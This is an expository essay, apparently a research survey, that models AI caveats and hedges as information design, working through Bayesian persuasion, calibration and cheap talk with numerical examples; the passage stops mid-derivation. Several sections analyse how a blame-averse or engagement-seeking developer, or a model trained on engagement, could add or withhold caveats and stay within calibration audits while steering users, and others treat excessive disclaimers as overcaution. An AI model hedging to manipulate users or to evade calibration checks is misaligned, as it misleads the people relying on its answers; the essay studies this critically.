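# AI caveats as information design: how warnings and hedges shape what users believe

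## What a caveat does: the basic model and a worked example

A caveat is any part of an AI model's answer that lowers or limits the user's confidence in it: a hedge such as "I think", a warning, a stated limit or a referral to an expert. Developers write rules about when their models should add caveats, and these rules affect what users believe and do. Economists study such rules as part of information design, the study of how one party's choice of what to reveal changes another party's decisions. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris use the term to cover several older bodies of work, including the theory of communication in games and Bayesian persuasion. Most of that work is about people, such as prosecutors, lobbyists and advertisers. Applying it to chatbots is an analogy, and how far the analogy holds depends on how users read caveats.

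OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, includes the example of a user who gets dizzy and briefly cannot see after standing up too quickly. The user asks a chatbot what is wrong. In the approved reply, the model explains that dizziness has many possible causes, that dizziness just after standing up typically results from orthostatic hypotension (a sudden drop in blood pressure), and that standing up slowly may prevent it. It then advises anyone with sudden, frequent or severe dizziness to consult a doctor. OpenAI classes the bare reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation.

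The user can now either follow the answer, by standing up more slowly, drinking more water and skipping the doctor, or book an appointment. Skipping the doctor saves time and money if the explanation is right, but may leave a heart or nerve condition untreated if it is wrong. Whether the caveats help the user choose depends on what they convey.

### Four things a caveat can report

A caveat may signal doubt about this particular answer, a risk in the world, the limits of the assistant, or a wish to avoid blame. One sentence can signal more than one of these, and users have to work out which.

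Doubt about the answer is the most direct thing a caveat can report. In the dizziness reply, "typically" expresses this doubt by leaving room for less common causes. OpenAI lists several sources of such doubt: gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, an unclear request, questions with no definitive answer, and predictions about the future. All of these affect how likely the particular answer is to be right, so the model should leave out this kind of caveat when it has good grounds for its answer.

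A warning can be about a risk in the world even when the answer itself is certain. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The approved reply gives the figure, four thirds of π cubic metres, and adds that explosives can involve serious safety risks, which does not make the figure any less certain. Drug warnings work the same way. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put 19 mental health cases to 41 language models and collected 35,055 answers. Among the answers on generalized anxiety, 541 mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, and 539 of those added a warning about dependence, a time limit or a remark that the drug is not a first choice. Users learn something about benzodiazepines from these caveats, but very little about how likely the model is to be wrong.

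Statements about the assistant's limits, such as "I am not a doctor", are true of every answer a chatbot gives. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counts a statement as a medical disclaimer only if it says explicitly that the model is not a licensed professional and that its answer is no substitute for professional advice. It excludes "consult your physician" because a referral does not describe the model's own limits. Flathers and colleagues also counted the two separately and found that 85% of answers advised seeing a professional, while 11% included a not-a-doctor statement. Referrals were also harder to identify: human coders who read the same answers agreed 93% of the time on whether a not-a-doctor statement was present, but only 77% of the time on whether the answer recommended a professional. One likely reason is that "see a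 doctor if it gets worse" can express doubt, a risk or a limit, and readers can't tell which from the words alone.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews linguistic research on why people hedge. They may do it to be polite, because the consequences are serious, or to avoid blame if they are wrong. Listeners seem to allow for this. In one experiment the review cites, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally prevalent. They may have assumed that the speaker was softening bad news.

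With a chatbot, the developer is usually the party that stands to lose, and outside pressure can strengthen its motive to include caveats. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, accepts financial, medical, legal or electoral advice only when the response includes a disclaimer. A developer who wants a good score therefore has a reason to attach one to every such answer, however confident the model is. By contrast, in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) worry that training a model always to recommend professional help on emotional topics could teach it to care "more about covering myself" than about the user. They also list excessive warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the faults of an overcautious answer.

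It is hard to tell from a text alone why its writer hedged. According to the linguist Ken Hyland, hedges both express precision and anticipate objections. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which draws on Hyland's account, compares a text with its source to separate ordinary caution from defensive writing, because a hedge by itself could be either. Chatbot users usually can't make this comparison because they have no source text.

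A caveat that expresses doubt about an answer should change how likely the user thinks the answer is to be right. A warning about a risk mostly changes what the user thinks is at stake. For example, a user who learns that dizziness can come from a heart condition has reason to want more certainty before deciding not to see a doctor. A statement that the assistant is not a doctor, or a phrase a developer adds for legal cover, need not change either belief.

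### Sender, receiver and hedging policy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the model that most of this literature builds on. A sender designs the information and a receiver acts on it. In the paper's leading example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The state is the relevant fact that the receiver does not know, here whether the defendant is guilty. The prior is the receiver's probability before any message arrives. The judge's prior for guilt is 0.3, which leads the judge to acquit, so acquittal is the default action. The sender chooses a signal, a rule that fixes the probability of each message in each state. The receiver knows the rule, sees one message, and uses Bayes' rule to form a posterior, the probability after the message.

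For caveats, the sender is the AI model or its developer, and the receiver is the user. The state is whether the answer is right, and the two possible messages are the answer with a caveat and the answer without one. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) sets out the order of events for language models: the sender publicly commits to a rule for choosing messages, chance determines the state, the sender sends a message under the rule, the receiver updates their beliefs and acts, and both receive their payoffs. In that paper, the sender is a model that tries to persuade the receiver of a claim. In the simplest case for caveats, the sender's goals match the user's exactly, though a developer with other aims might choose a different rule.

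The prosecutor's investigation can depend directly on whether the defendant is guilty, but an AI model's caveats can depend at best on its level of confidence in its answer. A hedging policy is therefore a rule that gives the probability of attaching a caveat at each level of confidence. The policy and the model's accuracy at each level together determine how often caveats appear on right answers and how often on wrong ones.

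A Bayesian user is one who knows a chatbot's hedging policy and updates by Bayes' rule. Kamenica (2019) describes the standard theory's decision-maker this way, as someone who understands how the information came about and reacts to it rationally. Few chatbot users know the hedging policy, so the Bayesian user is a benchmark for what a policy could achieve.

### Bayes' rule for a caveat

Let p be the prior probability that the answer is right. Let a be the probability that a right answer carries a caveat, and b the probability that a wrong answer carries one. A share p × a of all answers is both right and caveated, and a share (1 − p) × b is both wrong and caveated. The posterior after a caveat is the right part of that total:

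P(right | caveat) = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

The same rule is easier to use with odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

posterior odds = prior odds × (a / b)

The fraction a / b is the caveat's likelihood ratio, and it captures all the information the caveat gives about whether the answer is right. The caveat lowers the user's belief in the answer if the ratio is below 1 and leaves it unchanged if the ratio equals 1.

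The absence of a caveat is also evidence about an answer. Its likelihood ratio is (1 − a) / (1 − b), which is above 1 whenever a is below b, so if a caveat lowers a user's confidence in an answer, leaving it out raises that confidence. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the two posteriors average to the prior, so no hedging policy can make a Bayesian user more doubtful on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this averaging condition Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only limit Bayes' rule places on the beliefs a signal can produce.

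### The action threshold

A user decides whether to act on an answer by comparing the posterior with the action threshold, the lowest probability of the answer being right at which acting on it is worthwhile. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea in medicine in 1975. *How do physicians decide to treat* illustrates it with a doctor who sees a patient with a sore throat and cannot be sure that streptococcus is the cause. The doctor should prescribe an antibiotic only if the probability of infection is above the point at which prescribing and withholding it are equally good.

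The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives it as 1 / (1 + benefit / harm), where the benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and the harm is how much it hurts one who does not. *The threshold model revisited* starts from four outcomes, treating or not treating with the disease present or absent. Only the differences between them matter, so one can set the value of not treating to zero in both states and measure the value of treating against it.

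When a user acts on a chatbot's answer, the benefit is the gain if the answer is right and the harm is the loss if it is wrong. The threshold for acting varies between users, so two people can read the same answer, reach the same posterior and sensibly do different things because one has more to lose.

### The worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A model has high confidence in 70% of its answers, and 95% of those are right. It has low confidence in the other 30%, and 45% of those are right. Over 1,000 answers, the counts are as follows.

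| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 665 | 35 | 700 | 95% |
| Doubtful | 135 | 165 | 300 | 45% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

The model in the example can predict quite well where it will make mistakes, but *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that real models' unprompted hedges only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones.

A user gains 1 by acting on a right answer, loses 3 by acting on a wrong one, and gets 0 by not acting. Acting is better than not acting when the probability that the answer is right is above a threshold of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The user knows that the model is right 80% of the time, so the prior is 0.80.

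Suppose first that the model never adds a caveat. The user can rely only on the prior of 0.80, which is above the 0.75 threshold for acting, so the user acts on every answer. Over 1,000 answers, the user gains 800 and loses 600, for a net value of 200, or 0.20 per answer.

Now suppose the model attaches a caveat to every doubtful answer and to no confident one. Caveats then appear on 135 of the 800 right answers (0.169) and 165 of the 200 wrong ones (0.825), a likelihood ratio of about 0.205. The prior odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1, so a caveat lowers them to about 0.82 to 1, a probability of 0.45. Without a caveat, the likelihood ratio is 4.75, which raises the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. The user acts only on the 700 answers without a caveat. The 665 right ones gain 665 and the 35 wrong ones lose 105, a net value of 0.56 per answer across all 1,000.

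The improvement of 0.36 is a net figure. By ignoring the 300 doubtful answers, the user avoids 165 mistakes, with a combined loss of 495, but also passes up 135 right answers. OpenAI accounts for this tradeoff by ranking a hedged right answer below a confident right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. A user who could tell every right answer from every wrong one would reach 0.80, so the selective caveat falls 0.24 short, a gap that only a model better at identifying its own errors could close.

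The remaining baseline is the blanket disclaimer, a caveat on every answer whatever the model's confidence. Right and wrong answers now carry it equally often, both a and b are 1, and so is the likelihood ratio. The posterior is 0.80, the Bayesian user acts on everything, and the value is 0.20, the same as with no caveats at all. (A literal user, who never acts on an answer with a caveat, would get 0.)

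| Hedging policy | Probability right, with caveat | Probability right, without caveat | Bayesian user acts on | Value per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caveats | – | 0.80 | every answer | 0.20 |
| Blanket disclaimer | 0.80 | – | every answer | 0.20 |
| Caveat on doubtful answers only | 0.45 | 0.95 | answers without a caveat | 0.56 |

### When a caveat informs and when it matters

A caveat informs a Bayesian user only if it appears at different rates on right and wrong answers. A caveat that a model adds to every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does one it adds to half its answers at random.

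Many caveats in use barely meet this condition. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that AI disclaimers often recur across outputs regardless of topic, confidence or risk. ChatGPT displays a general notice asking users to check important facts, which OpenAI describes as "independent of model responses". Such a notice is what *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) calls framing. The sender chooses it before seeing the state, so it can shift a user's prior but cannot help the user tell one state from another. That shift might help a user who starts with too high an opinion of the model, but the user in the example already has the right prior and gets nothing from it.

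The same caveat can also mean different things from different models. Flathers and colleagues found the not-a-doctor statement in fewer than 2% of the answers from each of 21 models, but in 91% of those from Qwen 3.5 Plus. At the 91% rate, the statement in the worked example is most informative if every answer without it is right. Even then, an answer with the statement would have a 0.78 probability of being right, down from 0.80. This is still above 0.75, so the statement would not stop a Bayesian user from acting on any of the answers. The statement could in principle be strong evidence of an error if a model used it rarely, and only when there was reason to doubt the answer.

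Even an informative caveat matters only if it moves the posterior across the action threshold. Under the same selective policy, if the loss from a wrong answer is 0.5 instead of 3, the threshold drops to one third. The user then acts even at 0.45, and gains 0.70 per answer on average with or without the caveats. If the loss is 30, the threshold is about 0.97 and the user never acts, because even 0.95 is too low. In both cases the caveat is as informative as before, but it has no value to this user because it doesn't change their decision.

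Doctors apply the same standard to diagnostic tests. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a test is useful only if its result is likely to change the patient's treatment. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), a study of messages between language models, likewise proves that information about the receiver has value to the sender only if it changes which message is best. OpenAI has a similar rule of thumb for its models, which should express uncertainty when doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", taking into account how uncertain the model is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. These two factors correspond to the posterior and the loss.

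In the example, the selective caveat changes decisions for any user whose loss from a wrong answer is between about 0.8 and 19 times the gain from a right one. Its benefit is largest, 0.525 per answer, when the loss is 4. The threshold then equals the prior of 0.80, so the user could at best break even if the model never used caveats. Users with a larger loss would by default not act on the model's answers, so they benefit only from the answers that arrive without a caveat. A user who would lose 10 from a mistake gains nothing from a model that never hedges, but gains 0.315 per answer from one that adds caveats only to its less certain answers.

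## A hedging policy fixed in advance: Bayesian persuasion and calibration

The selective policy in the worked example puts a caveat on every doubtful answer and on no confident one. A developer that wanted exactly what the user wants would choose this policy, but developers have other interests too. One that fears complaints or lawsuits may prefer that users not act on its model's answers, and one that earns more when people rely on its product may prefer that they act more often. We can use Bayesian persuasion to work out the best hedging policy for each kind of developer and how much the user loses under it.

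### Commitment

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver knows the sender's rule, and the sender cannot distort or hide the result. This gives the sender commitment, the ability to fix a policy in advance that the receiver can rely on. The sender has less power in earlier models of communication, such as cheap talk. There it can send any message without penalty, whatever it knows, so the receiver has to guess why it chose that one. With commitment, the receiver doesn't have to guess, because the rule determines what each message means.

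Even so, the sender can steer a rational receiver. The judge in their example starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts at 0.5 or above. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. A finding of guilt then raises the judge's probability to exactly 0.5, so she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants in total, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

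Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several settings in which commitment is realistic. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, schools fix their grading policies in advance, and the major biomedical journals accept only clinical trials registered before anyone enrolled. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be a published hedging policy that outsiders could check. AI developers may be unable to commit to such a policy, but the results would still set an upper limit on what they could gain through communication, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game.

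An AI model may have access only to its confidence in an answer, not to whether the answer is right. The theory can allow for this by treating the most informative signal the sender could produce as the state. In the worked example, the state becomes the model's confidence, either a 0.95 or a 0.45 probability that the answer is right. The developer's hedging policy determines how well users can tell the two levels apart, and no policy can push a Bayesian user's posterior above 0.95 or below 0.45.

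Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, because each message can serve as a recommendation that the receiver follows. If a user can only act or not act, the sender needs only two messages, an answer with a caveat and an answer without one. More levels of hedging would not help a sender who faces a single user with a known threshold for acting, though they could help one who addresses many users with different thresholds.

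### The concave envelope

A hedging policy determines which posteriors the user ends up with and how often each occurs. The posteriors can take any values from 0.45 to 0.95 as long as they average to the prior, a condition called Bayes plausibility.

A graph of the sender's expected payoff at each user belief shows which policy is best. A policy that leads to two posteriors corresponds to two points on this graph, and the sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line that joins them. The sender therefore looks for the two points whose line is highest at the prior. For any prior, the best payoff the sender can get from any policy is the height of the concave envelope, which is the smallest concave function that never falls below the graph.

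The prosecutor's graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 when the judge's belief is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher. The envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, its height is therefore 0.6, which is the 60% conviction rate.

The shape of the graph also shows what kind of policy is best. If the graph is convex (it curves upwards), the sender should reveal everything it knows, and if it is concave, the sender can do no better than reveal nothing. If it is neither, as with a step, the best policy often reveals only part of what the sender knows.

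### Three senders

**The benevolent sender** has the same payoff as the user. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 3, acting at a belief of μ is worth μ − 3(1 − μ), or 4μ − 3. The user acts only when this is positive, so the payoff is 0 up to a belief of 0.75 and rises linearly after that. This graph is convex, so the best policy fully reveals the model's confidence by attaching caveats to exactly the doubtful answers. The envelope runs from 0 at a belief of 0.45 to 0.80 at a belief of 0.95. At the prior of 0.80 it is 0.56, which is the value per answer in the worked example.

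**The blame-averse sender** wants users not to act. Suppose it gets 1 whenever the user does not act and 0 otherwise. Without caveats the user, whose threshold is 0.75, acts on everything. Caveats on the doubtful answers alone would bring the posterior after a caveat down to 0.45, which is much lower than the sender needs. It can therefore add the same caveat to some of the confident answers as well. If it does this for a share x of them, the share of caveated answers that are right is

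(0.135 + 0.665x) / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This equals 0.75 when x is 9/14, or 450 of the 700 confident answers. At exactly 0.75 the user is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. A sender who doesn't want to rely on this could caveat slightly fewer confident answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 carry a caveat, and the user acts on the other 250. These are all confident answers, so 237.5 are right and 12.5 are wrong. The user gains 237.5 and loses 37.5, a net value of 0.20 per answer. This is down from 0.56 and no better than using no caveats.

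If the sender went further and caveated every answer, the user would ignore the caveats and act on every answer. Caveats deter this user only because the sender leaves them off a quarter of the answers.

**The engagement-seeking sender** wants users to act. Caveats don't help it with the user above, who acts on every answer by default. They can help with a user who would lose 9 from a wrong answer and so has a threshold of 0.9. This user does not act at the prior of 0.80 but would act on an answer known to be confident. With honest caveats, the user acts on the 700 confident answers, gaining 665 and losing 315, for a net value of 0.35 per answer.

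The posterior without a caveat is then 0.95, higher than the sender needs. The sender can leave the caveat off some doubtful answers until the share of uncaveated answers that are right falls to 0.9. It reaches that point by omitting the caveat from 7/27 (about 26%) of the doubtful answers. The user now acts on about 778 answers, of which 700 are right and about 78 wrong. The gain of 700 and the loss of 700 cancel, so the user's value falls to 0.

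| Sender | User's threshold | Answers with a caveat | Probability right, with caveat | Probability right, without caveat | User's value per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.75 | 30% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Blame-averse | 0.75 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Benevolent | 0.90 | 30% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Engagement-seeking | 0.90 | 22% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |

Both self-interested senders leave the user exactly as well off as they would be without caveats. This result reflects two general properties of the best signal, which Kamenica and Gentzkow prove. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that it is the right one. When the receiver takes an action the sender prefers, the receiver is generally indifferent between it and another. In the blame-averse case, the user acts only on answers they know to be confident, and after a caveat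 they are indifferent between acting and not acting. They would therefore do equally well by ignoring the caveats and always acting. Similarly, the user with the higher threshold would do equally well by never acting. The caveats still carry information, but the sender has designed them so that the user doesn't benefit from it.

The sender's gain here leaves the user worse off. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that with two actions the outcome of Bayesian persuasion is always Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would help one party without hurting the other. With more actions this can fail. The paper studies a receiver who chooses between one safe action and several risky ones, like a patient who could see a doctor or try one of several treatments at home. If the sender prefers the risky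 actions, the outcome is inefficient for a wide range of priors and receiver preferences. Some other assignment of actions to states would be better for both parties, although the receiver might not be willing to follow it.

Most developers presumably care about their users to some extent. Suppose a blame-averse developer values the user's payoff as much as the user does, and also gets a bonus of c each time the user does not act. Putting a caveat on a confident answer then gives the developer c but deprives the user of 0.80, the average value of acting on such an answer. The developer's best policy is therefore the honest one if c is below 0.80 and the full blame-averse one if c is above 0.80. The engagement-seeking developer departs from honesty only for a much larger bonus, because the cautious user loses 4.5 on average by acting on a doubtful answer. With these numbers, a fairly mild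 conflict of interest is enough to produce too many caveats, but producing too few takes a severe one.

Training could produce such a policy without a developer designing it. Cheng and You had language models argue for claims on controversial topics, with another language model as the receiver, and found that stronger models moved the receiver further in the sender's favour. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with a reward that depended only on what the receiver did, and it became about as persuasive as much larger models. This is indirect evidence, because arguing for a claim is a different task from adding caveats, but it suggests that a model trained on a measure of engagement could learn a self-serving hedging policy.

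Both self-interested policies leave the user exactly at their threshold, so small departures from Bayes' rule matter. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such departures. In one standard model, people under-react to evidence as if they had raised its likelihood ratio to a power below 1. The blame-averse sender's caveat has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which takes a Bayesian user from odds of 4 to 1 down to 3 to 1. A user who applied the square root of that ratio would stop at about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 0.78, and would still act on every answer. To deter this user, the sender would have to make its caveat more informative and attach it to only about 40% of the confident answers. The user would then get 0.33 per answer instead of 0.20, so under-reacting would protect them. Cheng and colleagues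 also found that small language models became more persuasive when trained against simulated receivers with varied updating rules than when trained against Bayesian ones alone, which suggests that a sender benefits from knowing how its receivers read its messages.

### What perfect calibration allows

Calibration doesn't guarantee that users benefit. Suppose the developer replaces its caveats with numbers, so that each answer comes with a stated probability of being right, and an auditor checks the numbers against the outcomes. The blame-averse developer's chatbot states 75% on 750 answers and 95% on the other 250, and the auditor finds that 75% of the first group and 95% of the second are right. The engagement-seeking developer's chatbot states 90% and 45%, and those figures are also correct. Both chatbots are perfectly calibrated, but users gain nothing from the numbers in either case.

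The posterior after a message is, by definition, the share of correct answers among those that carry it. So under any hedging policy, if the developer labels each message with its posterior, the labels are calibrated. Calibration rules out false labels, but it does not limit how the developer sorts answers into groups before labelling them.

Simeone's (2026) lecture notes, *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the extreme case, in which a forecaster ignores all the evidence and always states the base rate. This forecaster is calibrated, just like one who always states the true posterior. In the worked example, the first forecaster would state 80% on every answer, which is the numerical equivalent of a blanket disclaimer.

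Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, prove that a sender can fully exploit this freedom, even against a receiver who knows nothing about its policy. In their model, an expert issues a probability forecast in every period, and the receiver compares past forecasts with what happened. As long as the expert's record passes a calibration test, the receiver treats each forecast as the true probability and chooses the best action given that probability. If the record fails, the expert incurs a penalty.

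They illustrate the test with ten days of weather in which each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. A truthful forecaster states an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A second forecaster gives vaguer forecasts of only 60% or 40%. It rains on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and on two of the five with a 40% forecast, so both forecasters pass. A third, who states 100% and 0%, fails. Forecasts can therefore pass the test if they are vaguer than the true probabilities, but not if they are sharper.

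Jain and Perchet make this precise using mean-preserving contractions. Such a contraction merges some of the truthful forecasts into their weighted average, which keeps the overall mean and reduces the spread. In the long run, an expert can pass the test with a given distribution of forecasts if and only if that distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful one. The blame-averse policy is an example, because it merges the 300 answers at 45% with 450 of those at 95% to make 750 at 75%.

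Their main theorem is that an expert who knows the true probabilities can get exactly the Bayesian persuasion payoff, the height of the concave envelope over the range of truthful forecasts. The proof requires a stable random process and a penalty large enough that the expert never gains by failing the test. The expert does not have to announce or commit to a policy, because the need to keep passing the test has the same effect as commitment. A chatbot developer whose promises nobody believes could therefore steer users as effectively as one bound by contract, as long as the chatbot's stated probabilities kept matching the outcomes and users acted on them.

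In an application, Jain and Perchet consider a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the platform longer because they keep looking for information, while precise forecasts improve its reputation. For some weights on engagement and reputation, the platform's best calibrated policy is to state 15% or 85%. On a 5% day it states 15% with probability 8/9 and 85% with probability 1/9, and on a 95% day it does the reverse. Each forecast is accurate on average but less precise than the platform could make it.

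A good calibration record does not show that the forecaster knows anything either. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that someone with no knowledge of the process can produce calibrated forecasts for any sequence of events. Jain and Perchet find that such a forecaster can guarantee only a lower payoff than an informed one. When events follow an unknown but stable pattern, that payoff is roughly what an informed sender would get by revealing nothing. Steering users successfully therefore depends on knowledge. If the model in the worked example were right 80% of the time at both levels of confidence, every calibrated forecast would be 80%, and the developer could neither inform users nor steer them.

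Calibration still protects users in some ways. Simeone explains that someone who treats a calibrated prediction as the true probability when acting makes the best possible use of it and, on average, gets the payoff they expect. Jain and Perchet prove a related guarantee, that in the long run a receiver who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well as with any single action repeated every time. In the worked example, users get exactly this minimum from both senders. They get 0.20, the value of always acting, from the blame-averse sender and 0, the value of never acting, from the engagement-seeking one.

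An auditor would need more than the stated probabilities and the outcomes to catch either developer. In the blame-averse case, the evidence is that the 75% group combines 300 answers for which the model's confidence was lower with 450 for which it was higher. The auditor could discover this only by seeing the model's own confidence in each answer or estimating it independently.

### Allowing some calibration error

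No real model is perfectly calibrated, so any practical standard must tolerate some error. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a self-interested sender would use that tolerance. The sender observes an event that affects how likely an outcome is, but does not see the outcome itself. For a chatbot, the event could be its level of confidence, and the outcome whether its answer is right. The sender states a probability, and the user takes it at face value, knowing nothing about how the sender arrived at it.

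Their measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Let p be a stated probability and κ(p) the true share of right answers among those with that label. In its most common form, the error is the average distance between the two:

ECE = E |κ(p) − p|

Suppose two events are equally likely and the outcome has a probability of 0.3 after one and 0.9 after the other. A sender who always states 0.6 has a calibration error of zero, and so does one who states 0.3 and 0.9. If the sender states 0.4 and 0.7, the errors are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. Other versions of the measure give more weight to large errors, and the strictest counts only the largest, which here is 0.2. An outside standard limits the error to ε, and the sender may use any predictor within that limit.

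Feng and Tang's main idea is to split the sender's choice into two steps. The sender first picks a perfectly calibrated predictor, which can be any mean-preserving contraction of the truthful one. It then relabels some predictions, moving them away from the true shares by no more than ε on average. If the sender cares only about what the user does, as both self-interested senders in the worked example do, it loses nothing by working in this order. The problem then becomes a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear.

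The solution divides stated probabilities at two cut-offs between 0 and 1. Those below the lower cut-off are too low, those above the upper one are too high, and those in between are exactly right. Either outer region may be empty. A sender with a limited error budget uses it where each unit of error brings the largest payoff, and at the optimum all the mislabelled predictions bring the same return per unit of error. On a graph of the sender's payoff, the predictions that are too high therefore lie on one straight line and those that are too low on another, with slopes of equal size and opposite sign.

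Feng and Tang also solve the case of a user with two actions, and their formula applies directly to the engagement-seeking sender. The confident answers are right 95% of the time, so the sender can label them 90% and include some doubtful answers under the same label. Understating the confident answers offsets 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 of overstatement, and the error budget allows a further ε. Labelling every doubtful answer 90% would add 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 of overstatement. The sender can therefore present a share (0.035 + ε) / 0.135 of the doubtful answers as 90% certain.

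| Error budget | Doubtful answers labelled 90% | True share right under that label | User's value per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 90% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 41% | 88% | −0.20 |
| 0.05 | 63% | 84% | −0.50 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 80% | −1.00 |

If the sender has no error budget, the user does as well as if they had ignored the chatbot. Any budget makes the user worse off, and an average error of ten percentage points lets the sender present every answer as 90% certain. The blame-averse sender would instead use its budget to understate its confidence. An average error of five points lets it label every answer 75% when 80% are right. The user who needs 75% then never acts, and their value falls from 0.20 to 0.

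These numbers assume that the user keeps trusting the labels, and Feng and Tang acknowledge that users may stop trusting them if the error becomes too large. They also construct an example in which a somewhat larger budget makes both the sender and the user better off, so a smaller budget is not always better for users. For the two users in the worked example, however, payoffs fall steadily as the budget grows.

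Feng and Tang point out that real neural networks often show a similar pattern, with predictions that are too low near 0 and too high near 1. They suggest that their theorem could explain this by treating the quantity a network learns to optimize as the sender's payoff. This part of the paper is more speculative. Networks can also become overconfident by fitting their training data too closely, so an auditor who found this pattern in a chatbot's stated probabilities could not conclude from it that the developer was steering users.

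Feng and Tang give an algorithm that finds the best policy exactly for the average error and for the largest error, whether or not the sender's payoff also depends on the event. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of events and actions. They show that the problem is equivalent to a version of Bayesian persuasion in which the sender chooses both the signal and a limited bias in how the receiver updates. As in the original model, one message per action is then enough, which keeps the linear program small. For other versions of the error measure, they give an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum, with a running time that grows polynomially as the required precision increases. If regulators knew how accurate a model was at each level of confidence and what was at stake for its users, they could use the same methods to calculate, before writing a tolerance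 into a standard, how far it would let a developer steer those users.

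## Caveats that users cannot verify: cheap talk

Users can rely on a chatbot's stated probabilities if the developer has bound itself to a policy, or if someone keeps checking the probabilities against outcomes. Most caveats have neither safeguard. A user who reads "this could be serious" can't see what evidence the model has, and the developer usually faces no penalty if the warning is too strong. Economists call messages like this cheap talk. The choice of message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, the receiver can't verify it, and the sender makes it after learning the state of the world, without having committed to a rule beforehand.

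### A developer that wants extra caution

Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*. To apply it to caveats, let the state x be the true risk of acting on an answer, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The chatbot knows x and the user doesn't. After reading the chatbot's message, the user chooses a level of caution y, where 0 means no precautions and 1 means every precaution available. The user does best when y equals x. The developer would like y to equal x + b, where the bias b is the extra caution it wants, perhaps because it expects to take the blame for accidents. (In the formula for Bayes' rule, b had a different meaning, the share of wrong answers that carry a caveat.) Each side's loss is the squared distance from its own ideal:

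user's loss = (y − x)²

developer's loss = (y − x − b)²

Suppose b is 0.12 and the chatbot states the risk as a number. If users believed the number, the developer would want the chatbot to state 0.42 when the risk is 0.30. Users who expected this would subtract 0.12, so the developer would have a reason to add 0.24, and so on. The chatbot therefore cannot convey the exact risk in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

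Crawford and Sobel prove that the sender can still convey less precise information. In every equilibrium, the sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true state. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), who test language models on this game in *Truthful AI Advisors*, derive the intervals from the developer's choice at each boundary. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from r to s and the other from s to t. A user who knows only that the risk is in the lower interval does best to choose its midpoint, (r + s) / 2, and in the upper interval (s + t) / 2. The developer must prefer the lower message just below s and the upper message just above it, so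 at s itself it must be indifferent. Its ideal level of caution there, s + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

s + b = (r + 2s + t) / 4

Rearranging this gives the rule for the lengths:

t − s = (s − r) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. The first interval has a positive length only if

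2bN(N − 1) < 1

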